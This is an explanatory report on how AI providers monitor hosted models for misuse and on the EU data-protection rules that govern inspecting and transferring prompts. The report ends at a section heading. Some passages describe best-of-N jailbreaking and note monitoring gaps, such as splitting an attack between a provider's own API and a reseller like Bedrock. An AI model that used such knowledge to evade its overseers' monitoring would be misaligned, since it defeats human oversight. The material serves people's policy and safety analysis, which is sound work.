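# Data residency law and the feasibility of centralized AI misuse monitoring

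## How AI providers watch for misuse and where the records are kept

Most people and businesses use large AI models by sending text over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, which runs the model on servers it owns or rents and sends back an answer. The text they send is called a prompt, the answer is called an output, and a model used this way is called a hosted model. Because every prompt passes through the provider's servers, the provider can check it for signs of fraud, cyberattacks, weapons work or other harm. Checking prompts, outputs and the related account data in this way is called misuse monitoring.

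Providers act on the misuse they find. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in February 2026 that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. Monitoring works alongside other safeguards, chiefly training models to refuse harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review written for governments, describes these safeguards as layers that compensate for each other's weaknesses, and warns that skilled attackers can sometimes break through several layers. It also notes that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer cannot monitor it.

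The prompts a provider wants to inspect may contain patient notes, client files, unreleased source code and people's names. Privacy and secrecy laws restrict who may read such material, where it may go and how long anyone may keep it, and many customers add further restrictions by contract. These limits matter most for centralized monitoring, in which a provider brings records from many accounts, regions or companies to one place and compares them, which can reveal misuse that would not show up otherwise.

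### One request, from prompt to ban

When a software firm builds a product on Claude, Anthropic's model, the firm's program sends each request through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software call another's. The first check is a real-time classifier, an automated test that runs as the provider processes the request. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains, and several can run at once, each looking for one kind of harm. If a classifier flags a request as a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. This kind of check needs only the text being processed. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud, filters prompts and outputs while the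 model is answering, and its classifier models store neither.

By default, the provider keeps an abuse-monitoring log of prompts, outputs and classifier results for a set period so that it can review them later. OpenAI keeps these records for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people, according to its developer documentation. Thirty days is a common period, but Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Flagged material can be kept much longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a limit of two years for text that its classifiers flag and seven years for the classifiers' scores, so the scores can remain for five years after the text is deleted.

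A provider can use its logs to review behaviour over time. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, a scheme that cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a reviewer can't tell which from a single click. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic handles this. One model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a summary of a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single prompt, and a model writes a report on the whole pattern, usually for one user, with a harm rating and pointers to the interactions that a human should read. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives although nobody had listed that harm in its instructions. Anthropic's staff compared interaction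 summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was present. The reports on whole patterns matter more for catching a click farm but are harder to grade, and the team gives no such figures for them, saying only that in its experience they were highly reliable.

Review over time also depends on knowing whose behaviour it is. When the customer is a business, the provider sees the business's account, which thousands of people may use. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic invites such customers to send an optional identifier for each end user, hashed (scrambled so that the same person always gets the same code but the code does not reveal the name). Without it, a provider may know that someone at a customer is probing for malware but not whether it is one person or fifty.

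Human reviewers enter late in the monitoring process and see little of the traffic. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers read a flagged item together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because automated systems may miss intent. Microsoft's reviewers retrieve individual records by request number, from secured workstations, after a manager has approved the access. OpenAI's chief executive wants to limit human access further. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) promised features that would keep users' data private even from OpenAI's employees, with exceptions for automated monitoring and for human review of the gravest risks, such as threats to life or a massive cyberattack.

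If the reviewers confirm a violation, the provider can warn the user, limit the account or close it. OpenAI also weighs past violations when it picks a penalty, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, so a ban may rest on a record from months ago. It may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, which requires linking the accounts. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Microsoft emails Azure's business customers, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

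| Stage | What it needs | What it leaves in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifier | Content of the current request and answer | Nothing of necessity; often a score |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Content, plus metadata such as the account and the classifier results | Prompts, outputs and scores, often for 30 days |
| Automated review over time | History, tied to an account or end user | Summaries and flags, depending on the design |
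| Human review | Flagged content, the conversation around it, past behaviour | A decision, and at some providers a log of who looked |
| Warning or ban | Identity, including links between accounts | A record of the violation |

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract setting that keeps most of a customer's prompts and responses out of the provider's logs. Under ZDR, OpenAI does not retain prompts or responses after it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law obliges it to report such material. Anthropic's exceptions are wider. It may hold flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even for a ZDR customer, according to its *API and data retention*, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Both companies still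 run real-time classifiers under ZDR, so requests are checked even when they are not stored.

### Three meanings of "centralized"

People who argue about centralized monitoring often have different arrangements in mind, and the law treats them differently.

In its narrowest sense, centralized monitoring means that one provider pools the records of its own accounts and regions. Anthropic does this when it looks for attack patterns across many accounts. Microsoft, by contrast, keeps a separate abuse-monitoring store in each geography and separates the records inside it by customer. Pooling is also harder when a cloud company resells a model. When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, Amazon's cloud division (AWS) stores the retained prompts and does not share them with the company that made the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.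 If an attacker splits the work between Anthropic's own API and Bedrock, each company therefore holds only part of the record.

"Centralized" can also describe an outside service that screens prompts from many customers and returns a verdict on each. Microsoft sells such a service, *Azure AI Content Safety*, priced by use, and runs the prompts and outputs of the OpenAI models it hosts through the same classifiers. Under privacy law, the service is another party that handles the text. How much it improves detection depends on whether it compares customers with each other. If it checks each text separately and keeps no record, it is centralized only in that one company runs it.

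The most ambitious arrangement is a body that pools records from several providers or collects them for a government. A limited version already exists for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes how the company bans accounts involved with apparent material of this kind and reports them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Other AI companies have the same duty to report. NCMEC receives reports of what the companies have already found. A body that received ordinary prompts, most of them innocent, would need a very different legal justification.

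### Where the data is, and whose law reaches it

Four terms that sound alike describe the geography of these records.

Data residency is a commitment, usually in a contract, to store data in a region the customer picks, and sometimes to process it there too. If a firm picks Australia from OpenAI's list, OpenAI stores the firm's data in Australia but does not promise to run the model there, and may process and temporarily hold prompts elsewhere. The commitment also doesn't cover account details and usage statistics, which are important for finding suspicious accounts.

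The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, records two definitions of data localization. The narrow one covers only explicit government requirements to store or process data inside the country, while the broader one covers any government rule with that effect. Sweden's Accounting Act, for instance, requires companies to keep accounting records in Sweden for seven years. A rule like this requires a local copy but does not forbid a second copy abroad, so it need not prevent anyone from pooling records. Other localization laws do prevent pooling because they ban export outright.

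A cross-border transfer happens when personal data goes to another country or becomes accessible from there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions on transfers without defining the word. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, filled the gap in EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). Its test has three parts, and all must hold:

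- the party sending the data is subject to the GDPR for that processing;
- it discloses the data, or makes it available, to another controller (a party that decides why and how to use personal data) or processor (a party that handles data on a controller's instructions);
- the recipient is in a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), or is an international organisation.

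Viewing a file from outside the EU can count as a transfer under the GDPR. If a contractor in Manila opens a European customer's log to investigate a flag, that is a transfer, even though the file stays on its server in Frankfurt. If no second controller or processor gets access, the EDPB treats the work as internal processing. The transfer rules then do not apply, even when the work is done outside the EU, but the rest of the GDPR does.

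"Sovereignty" is the loosest of the four terms. Buyers and politicians generally use it to mean freedom from foreign legal control. A log stored in Frankfurt is resident in Germany, but it is not sovereign in this sense if a foreign court can order the company that runs the server to hand it over. European regulators share the underlying concern. The EDPB tells companies that process data abroad to take account of conflicting national laws and disproportionate government access, whether or not a transfer has taken place.

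A provider may store data in one place, process it in another, and give access to people in a third. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating these as a single location. Under Microsoft's "Global" option, Microsoft may process a prompt in any geography where it runs the model. The stored data, including the abuse-monitoring store, stays in the geography the customer chose, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers also work in that area. A French company's prompt could therefore be processed on another continent, stored in a log in France, and read by a reviewer in Dublin. The the statement "Our data stays in Europe" would be true of the storage and review but false of the processing. A localization law may apply only to the log, while the transfer rules also cover the reviewer's access to it.

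### Why providers want the history

A provider could avoid many of these problems by storing nothing, but Anthropic decided against this for its strongest models. Since June 2026, it has required 30 days of data retention for "covered models", which it considers capable enough to need extra retention and monitoring terms. The rule also applies to customers who previously had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the requirement using the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each request looks like an isolated oddity, and the attack is visible only across the series. Anthropic gives the same reason for retaining data to detect state espionage and data extortion campaigns.

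OpenAI agrees that a check on one interaction can miss misuse, such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts and threats disguised as routine research. In August 2026 it previewed a different remedy from Anthropic's, a system that looks for patterns in records under the customer's control and sends OpenAI only a short safety signal. The Axios article *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this system with Anthropic's rule. Anthropic has since relaxed its rule by letting some eligible customers use ZDR with certain covered models for a limited time while it introduces storage that the customer controls, according to its *Covered Models*.

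Terms that change this much within six months are commercial terms. OpenAI wrote that retention requirements conflict, for many organizations, with "their security obligations or commitments to the people they serve", a phrase that covers constraints of very different force. A hospital under a secrecy statute cannot waive that duty by contract. A software company that promised its clients that no supplier would keep their code can renegotiate with them. A company that simply dislikes having strangers read its prompts can change its mind, or pay for a design that makes the choice unnecessary. It therefore matters whether each obstacle to central monitoring comes from law, a contract or a customer's preference, and, if it comes from law, whether the law forbids the monitoring or only sets conditions on it.

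## Whether the GDPR allows prompts to be inspected

The GDPR governs any use of personal data, even when the data stays inside a single EU country. Suppose a recruitment agency in Lyon sends prompts to a model running in France, and the provider's French staff review the flagged ones there. The GDPR's transfer rules do not apply, but the provider still needs a legal basis for inspecting the prompts.

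Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A request for a sorting algorithm appears to contain none, but it becomes personal data once the provider logs it under a named person's account. Replacing the name with a hashed identifier may not change that. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the party that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. A provider that receives only hashes could argue that the identifiers are not personal data in its hands, but the agency's prompts also contain many CVs, which usually identify people.

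### Why a check that stores nothing still counts

Article 4 of the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including consultation, use, storage and erasure. A real-time classifier therefore processes any personal data in a prompt, even if it reads the prompt only in memory and keeps nothing. Classifiers still run under zero data retention (ZDR), so ZDR does not take a customer's prompts outside the GDPR.

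Not storing prompts does make the later tests easier to pass. An in-memory check is the easiest kind of monitoring to justify, because nobody can leak or reread a prompt that no longer exists, and the model had to process the text anyway to answer.

The rules on inspecting prompts are largely the same when the user is a private individual. Someone who types a friend's diagnosis into a chatbot for personal reasons falls under the GDPR's household exemption, but the exemption does not extend to the company that runs the chatbot.

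### Who is controller and who is processor

The GDPR places most duties on the controller and fewer on the processor. Regulators and courts identify the controller by looking at who decides in practice why and how to use the data, whatever the contract calls the parties. A company can be the processor for one use of a prompt and the controller for another.

If the Lyon agency wants to stop its staff from ranking candidates by ethnicity and tells the provider to screen prompts for this, the provider is a processor. Article 28(3) requires a contract and limits the provider to the agency's documented instructions, so the agency must have the legal basis, and the provider may not use what it finds for its own ends. This makes it difficult to correlate prompts across accounts, because the agency can't authorise the provider to search other customers' records. Each customer could instruct the provider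 to pool its data with the rest, as companies do when they join a shared spam filter, but any of them could later withdraw.

Monitoring for the provider's own safety purposes is different because the provider chooses which harms to look for, sets the retention period and decides whom to ban, and does so to protect itself and the public. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A provider that openly announces its own monitoring is a controller under the ordinary definition in Article 4. In either case, the provider needs its own legal basis and must itself inform the people concerned, and the agency needs a legal basis for disclosing candidates' data to the provider for that purpose.

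Providers can contest this by writing abuse monitoring into the description of the service, so that a customer who buys the service also instructs the provider to monitor. Under EDPB guidance, a processor may draft the standard terms, but only the controller may decide which data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it. By that standard, Anthropic's retention rule for covered models looks like a controller's decision, because Anthropic chose both the period and the purpose.

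The agency could instead hire an outside company, which would be its processor, to screen prompts before they reach the model. If that company runs its software on another firm's cloud, or sends the text to another firm's model, those firms become sub-processors. Article 28(2) then requires the agency's written authorisation, either for each sub-processor or in general. If the authorisation is general, the screening company must tell the agency before adding or replacing a sub-processor, so that the agency can object. Under Article 28(4), the screening company must bind its sub-processors to the same data protection duties, and it stays liable to the agency if they breach those duties.

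In October 2024 the EDPB adopted an opinion on such chains at the Danish regulator's request, National Law Review reported. According to a summary on Mondaq, the opinion will probably mean more auditing and documentation for controllers, when they choose a processor and while they work with it. A small agency may find that burdensome for a service it bought to reduce its risks.

If an outside service keeps every customer's prompts for its own research on new attacks, it goes beyond a processor's role and becomes a controller for that use, with all of a controller's duties. Yet comparing prompts across customers is how such a service could find attacks that no single customer would notice.

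### The six legal bases

Article 6 allows processing only on one of six legal bases, and a controller must identify one before it starts. Consent is the best known, and Etienne Wery, a Belgian lawyer, thinks companies often seek it by reflex. Wery (2026) points out in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that the conditions for valid consent are strict and that people can always withdraw it. Consent hardly works for misuse monitoring, because a fraudster would refuse and the job candidates in the agency's prompts never had the chance to agree.

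The Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of data from other websites and apps, that a contract can justify processing that is objectively indispensable to performing it. The contract must be with the person whose data is processed. The agency's candidates have no contract with the AI provider. A consumer with a chatbot subscription does, but the chatbot can answer questions without a 30-day log, so the log is not indispensable to the contract.

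Protecting someone's life is another legal basis, and it could justify alerting the emergency services about a suicidal user. In the *Meta* judgment, however, the Court refused to let a commercial social network process everybody's data on this basis for abstract, preventive reasons. The public-task basis requires a task laid down in EU or national law, which a private AI company would rarely have.

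Under Article 6(3), a company can rely on "legal obligation" only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state. OpenAI's duty under US law to report child abuse material therefore cannot serve as this basis for European data. A voluntary industry code or a company's own safety policy does not qualify either.

A fairly general EU provision can still serve as a legal basis for processing personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires platforms to protect minors but leaves much of the method up to the platforms. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept this duty as a possible legal basis, provided the platform demonstrates that its processing is necessary and proportionate.

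The nearest equivalent for AI misuse is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from the models' use. A provider could argue by analogy with the DSA that this duty covers some monitoring. The argument would be easier to make for an in-memory check on requests about weapons than for a log of all traffic, since Article 55 does not mention keeping prompts. A law that expressly ordered monitoring would settle the question of legal basis but would face other limits, which are discussed in "Proposals for compulsory monitoring and the legal limits on them".

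### A 30-day log and the legitimate-interests test

That leaves Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, treat this legal basis as neither a last resort nor a default. A controller must show that the interest is legitimate, that the processing is necessary to pursue it, and that the interests or rights of the people concerned do not override it. It should document all this in advance.

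The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and present rather than speculative. Two of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation, support the provider's case. Recital 47 recognises processing strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest. Recital 49 does the same for network and information security, which includes preventing unauthorised access, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it fails.

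Recitals 47 and 49 cover only some of the misuse a provider looks for. Stolen API keys fit recital 49 well, and romance scams fit recital 47. But a user who asks for help with ransomware to use against a hospital is not attacking the provider's network, and someone seeking a recipe for a nerve agent may not be defrauding anybody. In those cases the provider would have to rely on the interests of potential victims, which Article 6(1)(f) permits, or on its own interest in preventing its product from causing harm.

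The provider's stated purpose also matters. In *Meta*, the Court held that collecting data to help the police prevent and prosecute crime cannot, in principle, be a legitimate interest of an essentially commercial company. Under Recital 50, however, reporting possible crimes in individual cases is a legitimate interest. A log designed to protect a service and the people it might harm is therefore easier to defend than one designed to store evidence, even if both contain the same records. "Safety" alone is too vague a purpose because it doesn't specify which data the provider needs.

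Necessity is harder to prove. Under the EDPB's test, the provider fails if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Instead of keeping everyone's full prompts for 30 days, the provider could check prompts only in memory, store only the flagged ones, keep short summaries and delete the originals, or analyse records that stay with the customer.

A system that stores only flagged prompts may miss Best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many variations of a prompt, if each variation looks harmless. Summaries are a better option because Sumers and colleagues found theirs to be accurate, though their system still pointed human reviewers to the original conversations.

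Under the words "just as effectively", the legality of a central log depends partly on how well the alternatives detect misuse. If OpenAI's system for searching records under the customer's control detects as much as a central log, a provider could no longer base the central log on legitimate interests. If it misses attacks spread across several customers, the provider can still argue that the log is necessary. A provider that relies on Article 6(1)(f) therefore has a reason to measure how much misuse its logs help it detect, and a regulator has a reason to ask for the figures. Google might also have to explain why it needs to keep Gemini API logs for 55 days when others keep theirs for 30.

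The last condition requires weighing the provider's interest against the effect on people. The EDPB looks at the kind of data, the impact, what people reasonably expect and any measures that limit the harm. An agency employee who has read the provider's terms might expect some monitoring, but a candidate whose CV the employee pasted into a prompt probably doesn't know that the provider exists. Automated deletion counts in the provider's favour because it removes most prompts before any human reads them.

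The final guidelines also help the provider with the balancing test. Under the 2024 draft, controllers could count only safeguards that went beyond what the GDPR already required. Wery explains that the required safeguards now count too, along with the benefits of the processing. An AI provider can therefore cite its access controls and short deletion period, even though the GDPR requires measures of that kind. Wery thinks the guidelines leave open how far a regulator may replace a controller's reasonable assessment with its own.

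People can also object under Article 21. The provider must then stop processing their data unless it shows compelling grounds that override their interests. A provider would usually have strong grounds for refusing, since attackers could object to avoid being logged, but it has to justify each refusal individually.

A log of this kind has a good chance of passing if the provider restricts access, uses software for the first review and uses the records for nothing else. A provider that keeps the same text for a year in case it proves useful has a weaker case.

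### Sensitive data

Article 9 is a bigger obstacle. It prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and certain genetic and biometric data. Legitimate interests is not among its ten exceptions. A provider that passes the legitimate interests test in Article 6 can therefore still have no lawful way to keep a prompt about someone's depression.

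The prohibition covers much ordinary traffic. In *Meta*, the Court held that if a company collects data as a block and cannot separate the items when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. An abuse-monitoring log looks much like such a block, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses and a provider cannot tell which prompts are sensitive without examining them.

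The exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data are poorly suited to inspecting prompts. Explicit consent is no more practical than ordinary consent, and users have not "manifestly made public" what they type into a private chat. The exception for legal claims may cover the records of a confirmed attack, but not a month of everyone's conversations. The exception for substantial public interest would fit, but it requires a basis in EU or national law.

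The division of roles matters most here. A hospital can process patient notes under the exception for health care, and a provider acting as the hospital's processor is covered by the same exception. If the provider then keeps the notes to look for misuse for its own purposes, it becomes a controller and needs its own exception, and the one for health care is unlikely to apply.

A provider might compare itself to a search engine, which cannot avoid indexing some pages that contain sensitive data. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the Court applied Article 9 to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so in practice it applies when someone asks them to remove a link. An AI provider could argue that it, too, receives sensitive text without seeking it and should have to act only once it finds some. The analogy is imperfect because a search engine indexes pages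 that others have already published, while an AI provider chooses to keep private text.

### Suspected crimes

Under Article 10, a company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. A record such as "Account flagged for suspected malware development" might fall under this rule. In *GC*, the Court treated information about criminal proceedings as covered even if they did not end in a conviction, but a private company can suspect an offence without any proceedings having begun. IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, has asked for clarification of which crime-related data Article 10 covers.

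National laws fill part of the gap. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets a company process such data to protect itself against crimes committed or expected against it or its staff. That would help with a customer who pays with stolen cards, but it is less useful against one who writes malware to attack somebody else, which AI providers worry about more.

Breaches of a provider's usage policy are often not crimes, so a provider can limit the problem by recording the breach rather than accusing the user of an offence. Calling it a policy breach won't help if the record plainly describes a crime.

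### Automated bans

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Blocking an answer will rarely meet that threshold, but closing an account that a freelance programmer depends on could. It is hard to tell in advance which decisions will qualify. In its guidelines on the DSA, the EDPB did not rule out that even an automated choice of which posts to show someone could be such a decision when the consequences are serious.

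The *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) extends the rule to scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and banks used the result. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

Outside screening is a close parallel. If a screening company rates users from 0 to 1 for risk, and the Lyon agency's software closes every account above 0.9, the rating itself could be the decision. Adding an employee who approves every closure without looking at the evidence would not change that. The reviewer has to be able to change the result, and therefore needs the flagged text and enough time to read it.

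Article 22 permits fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The contract exception might cover an automatic ban on a consumer who breaks the terms, but the provider would have to show why a human could not decide, and let the person obtain human review and contest the result. This exception does not apply if the decision is based on sensitive data. Recital 71 refers to laws that would authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud or keep a service secure, so the EU's legislators had this kind of use in mind but left it to other laws to authorise.

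### Limits on the records themselves

Article 5 applies whatever legal basis the provider uses. Its purpose limitation principle means that a provider can't freely reuse records kept to catch misuse for training or marketing. Its minimisation principle means collecting no more than the purpose requires. A provider can comply with minimisation by having software check prompts first and staff read only those it flags.

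The GDPR's storage limitation principle sets no fixed number of days, so each retention period needs its own justification. In a second case involving SCHUFA, also decided in 2023, the Court held that credit agencies could not keep records of discharged debts for longer than the public insolvency register did. Misuse monitoring has no comparable public register to use as a benchmark. A thirty-day period fits attacks that unfold over several weeks, and Anthropic can justify keeping flagged text for two years by the need to recognise repeat offenders. The seven years it allows for classifier scores are harder to justify, because neither the user nor a reviewer can check a score once the text it was based on has been deleted.

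Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and the measures against them, when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Its listed examples include large-scale processing of sensitive data or data about offences, so a big provider's log would probably need an assessment. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the provider must consult the regulator before it starts processing. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a manual on language models that the EDPB commissioned from an expert, covers how to estimate the probability and severity of privacy risks. It supplements the formal assessment but does not replace it.

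### The AI Act's exception and the Digital Omnibus

The EU has already passed a law that allows sensitive data protected by Article 9 to be used for a particular AI purpose. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

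The AI Act has a clause that allows sensitive data to be used to detect bias, but no equivalent for detecting misuse. A developer may examine health data to check whether a hiring system disadvantages disabled people, but has no equally clear permission to keep health data in a log that might reveal an attack. Copying the bias clause would solve only part of the problem, because its ban on access by other parties would stop companies from pooling sensitive records.

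The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a broader provision. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process sensitive data to prevent or detect unlawful acts if asking for consent would defeat that purpose and the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

The EU's current reform, the Digital Omnibus, could have addressed this gap. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its two main parts have moved at different speeds. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act part on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) that it had approved the changes on 16 June. Europe's data protection authorities had asked for strict limits on using sensitive data to correct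 bias, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

The GDPR changes are not yet final. According to a note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, the Commission's proposal included a new Article 88c, on legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI systems, and a new exception to Article 9. The word "operating" could matter a great deal, since a provider might argue that monitoring for misuse is part of operating a model safely. In member states' comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected in March that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

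Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition might have taken some hashed user records outside the GDPR. White also reports that the position includes safeguards for using sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training. The article doesn't mention misuse detection. The Commission had also wanted to change Article 22, but the Council's first draft appeared to drop the idea, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

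Negotiations on the GDPR part can start only when Parliament has its own position. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament on the GDPR and the related rules for electronic communications. As of December 2026, providers therefore still have to work with the existing GDPR.

### Ordinary security or blanket scanning

Lawyers can read these rules in two ways. On the more permissive reading, misuse monitoring is ordinary security work. Email services have scanned messages for spam and viruses for decades, and the GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. The DSA also allows for services that look for illegal content on their own initiative. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to the public consultation on its DSA guidelines welcomed its confirmation that legitimate interests can cover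 such searches.

In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, which the marketplace can hardly do without screening advertisements. But someone who asks a chatbot about a miscarriage, unlike an advertiser, does not expect the public to read what they write.

The stricter reading starts from that difference. A log of all prompts covers millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and it records questions they might not ask a doctor or a friend. EU law restricts comparable scanning. Messaging services may search private communications for child sexual abuse only under a special exemption from the confidentiality rules. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that Parliament backed a more limited version of that exemption in July 2026. Critics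 can argue that if scanning for one of the gravest crimes needs its own exemption, a provider's own balancing exercise should not be enough to justify scanning for everything its usage policy prohibits.

Those confidentiality rules protect messages between people, and a prompt is addressed to the provider's own system, so the comparison is not exact. The permissive reading is stronger on Article 6, especially since the EDPB's November guidelines, and it is convincing for real-time checks and for logs kept briefly with strict access limits. The stricter reading is stronger on Article 9, because no exception clearly covers a provider that keeps sensitive prompts for its own purposes, even if it limits access carefully. A regulator that wanted to challenge central monitoring without disputing the value of security could start with Article 9.

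## Sending European prompts abroad for inspection

The GDPR allows personal data to leave Europe if the transfer meets the conditions in Articles 44 to 49. These conditions apply again if the recipient sends the data on to another country. The provider therefore needs both a lawful way to transfer a European prompt and a legal basis for inspecting it before an analyst in California or Manila reads it (see "Whether the GDPR allows prompts to be inspected").

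### When a reviewer abroad triggers the transfer rules

Under the EDPB's three-part test, the transfer rules apply when an outside contractor in Manila opens a log stored in Frankfurt, but whether they apply can depend on who employs the reviewer. OneTrust's *EDPB clarifies scope of data transfers* describes the regulators' example of George, an employee of a Polish company who opens its data from outside the EU. No transfer takes place because George is part of the company. The same is true of an employee of an AI provider's Irish company who checks a flag while travelling, but not of a colleague employed by the American parent, because companies in one group can be separate controllers or processors. The exception therefore rarely covers a permanent review team abroad, which a provider usually employs through a local company.

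Consumers who type directly into a chatbot run by a company outside Europe do not make a transfer under the GDPR, since they are neither controllers nor processors. The GDPR can still apply to that company because it offers its service to people in the EU. If the company then sends their prompts to another firm outside Europe for screening, that is a transfer.

### Adequacy decisions, contracts and exceptions

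The simplest route is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Data can then go there without further authorisation. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2025), listed fifteen countries and territories with such decisions in May 2025, including the UK, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The US decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. India, the Philippines and Kenya, where technology companies hire many outsourced reviewers, were not on the list.

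Without an adequacy decision, the sender needs one of the safeguards in Article 46. Most companies use standard contractual clauses (SCCs), which the Commission has written and the parties may not weaken. The recipient promises to protect the data, tell the sender about government demands for it, and challenge demands that look unlawful. People whose data is sent can enforce many of these promises themselves. A corporate group can instead ask regulators to approve binding corporate rules for transfers among its companies, which could suit a provider with its own review offices around the world.

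In *Schrems II* (2020), which arose from Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook's transfers to the United States, the EU's Court of Justice upheld standard contractual clauses (SCCs). But because a contract cannot bind a foreign government, the court required companies to check whether the recipient can keep its promises under local law. If it can't, the sender must either close the gap with additional measures or stop the transfer. For a review office, this check, known as a transfer impact assessment, would cover which agencies can demand the records, whether a court controls those agencies, and whether a European could obtain a remedy.

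Misuse monitoring is unusually hard to protect with such extra measures because both reviewers and classifiers need readable text. In its 2021 recommendations on these measures, the EDPB accepted strong encryption for a backup stored abroad, provided the keys stay in Europe. But it could not think of an effective technical measure for a recipient who needs readable text in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. A provider could replace names with codes before sending a prompt, which the EDPB accepts if the recipient country's authorities cannot identify anyone even with other information they hold. However, a prompt about a dispute between two named neighbours in a small town may identify them even after software removes their names.

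Article 49 provides exceptions for particular situations. One applies when a person who knows the risks explicitly consents. Others cover transfers necessary for a contract, for legal claims, for important public interests recognised in EU or national law, or to save a life when the person concerned cannot consent. A provider could use the legal-claims exception to send its American lawyers the records of one attacker it plans to sue, but not to send them everybody's logs each night.

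The article ends with a fallback that allows transfers for "compelling legitimate interests" when no other route is available. The transfer must not be repetitive and may concern only a limited number of people, and the company must inform both the regulator and the people concerned. Continuous monitoring fails the first two conditions, and a provider investigating a fraud ring may not want to notify the people concerned.

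### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

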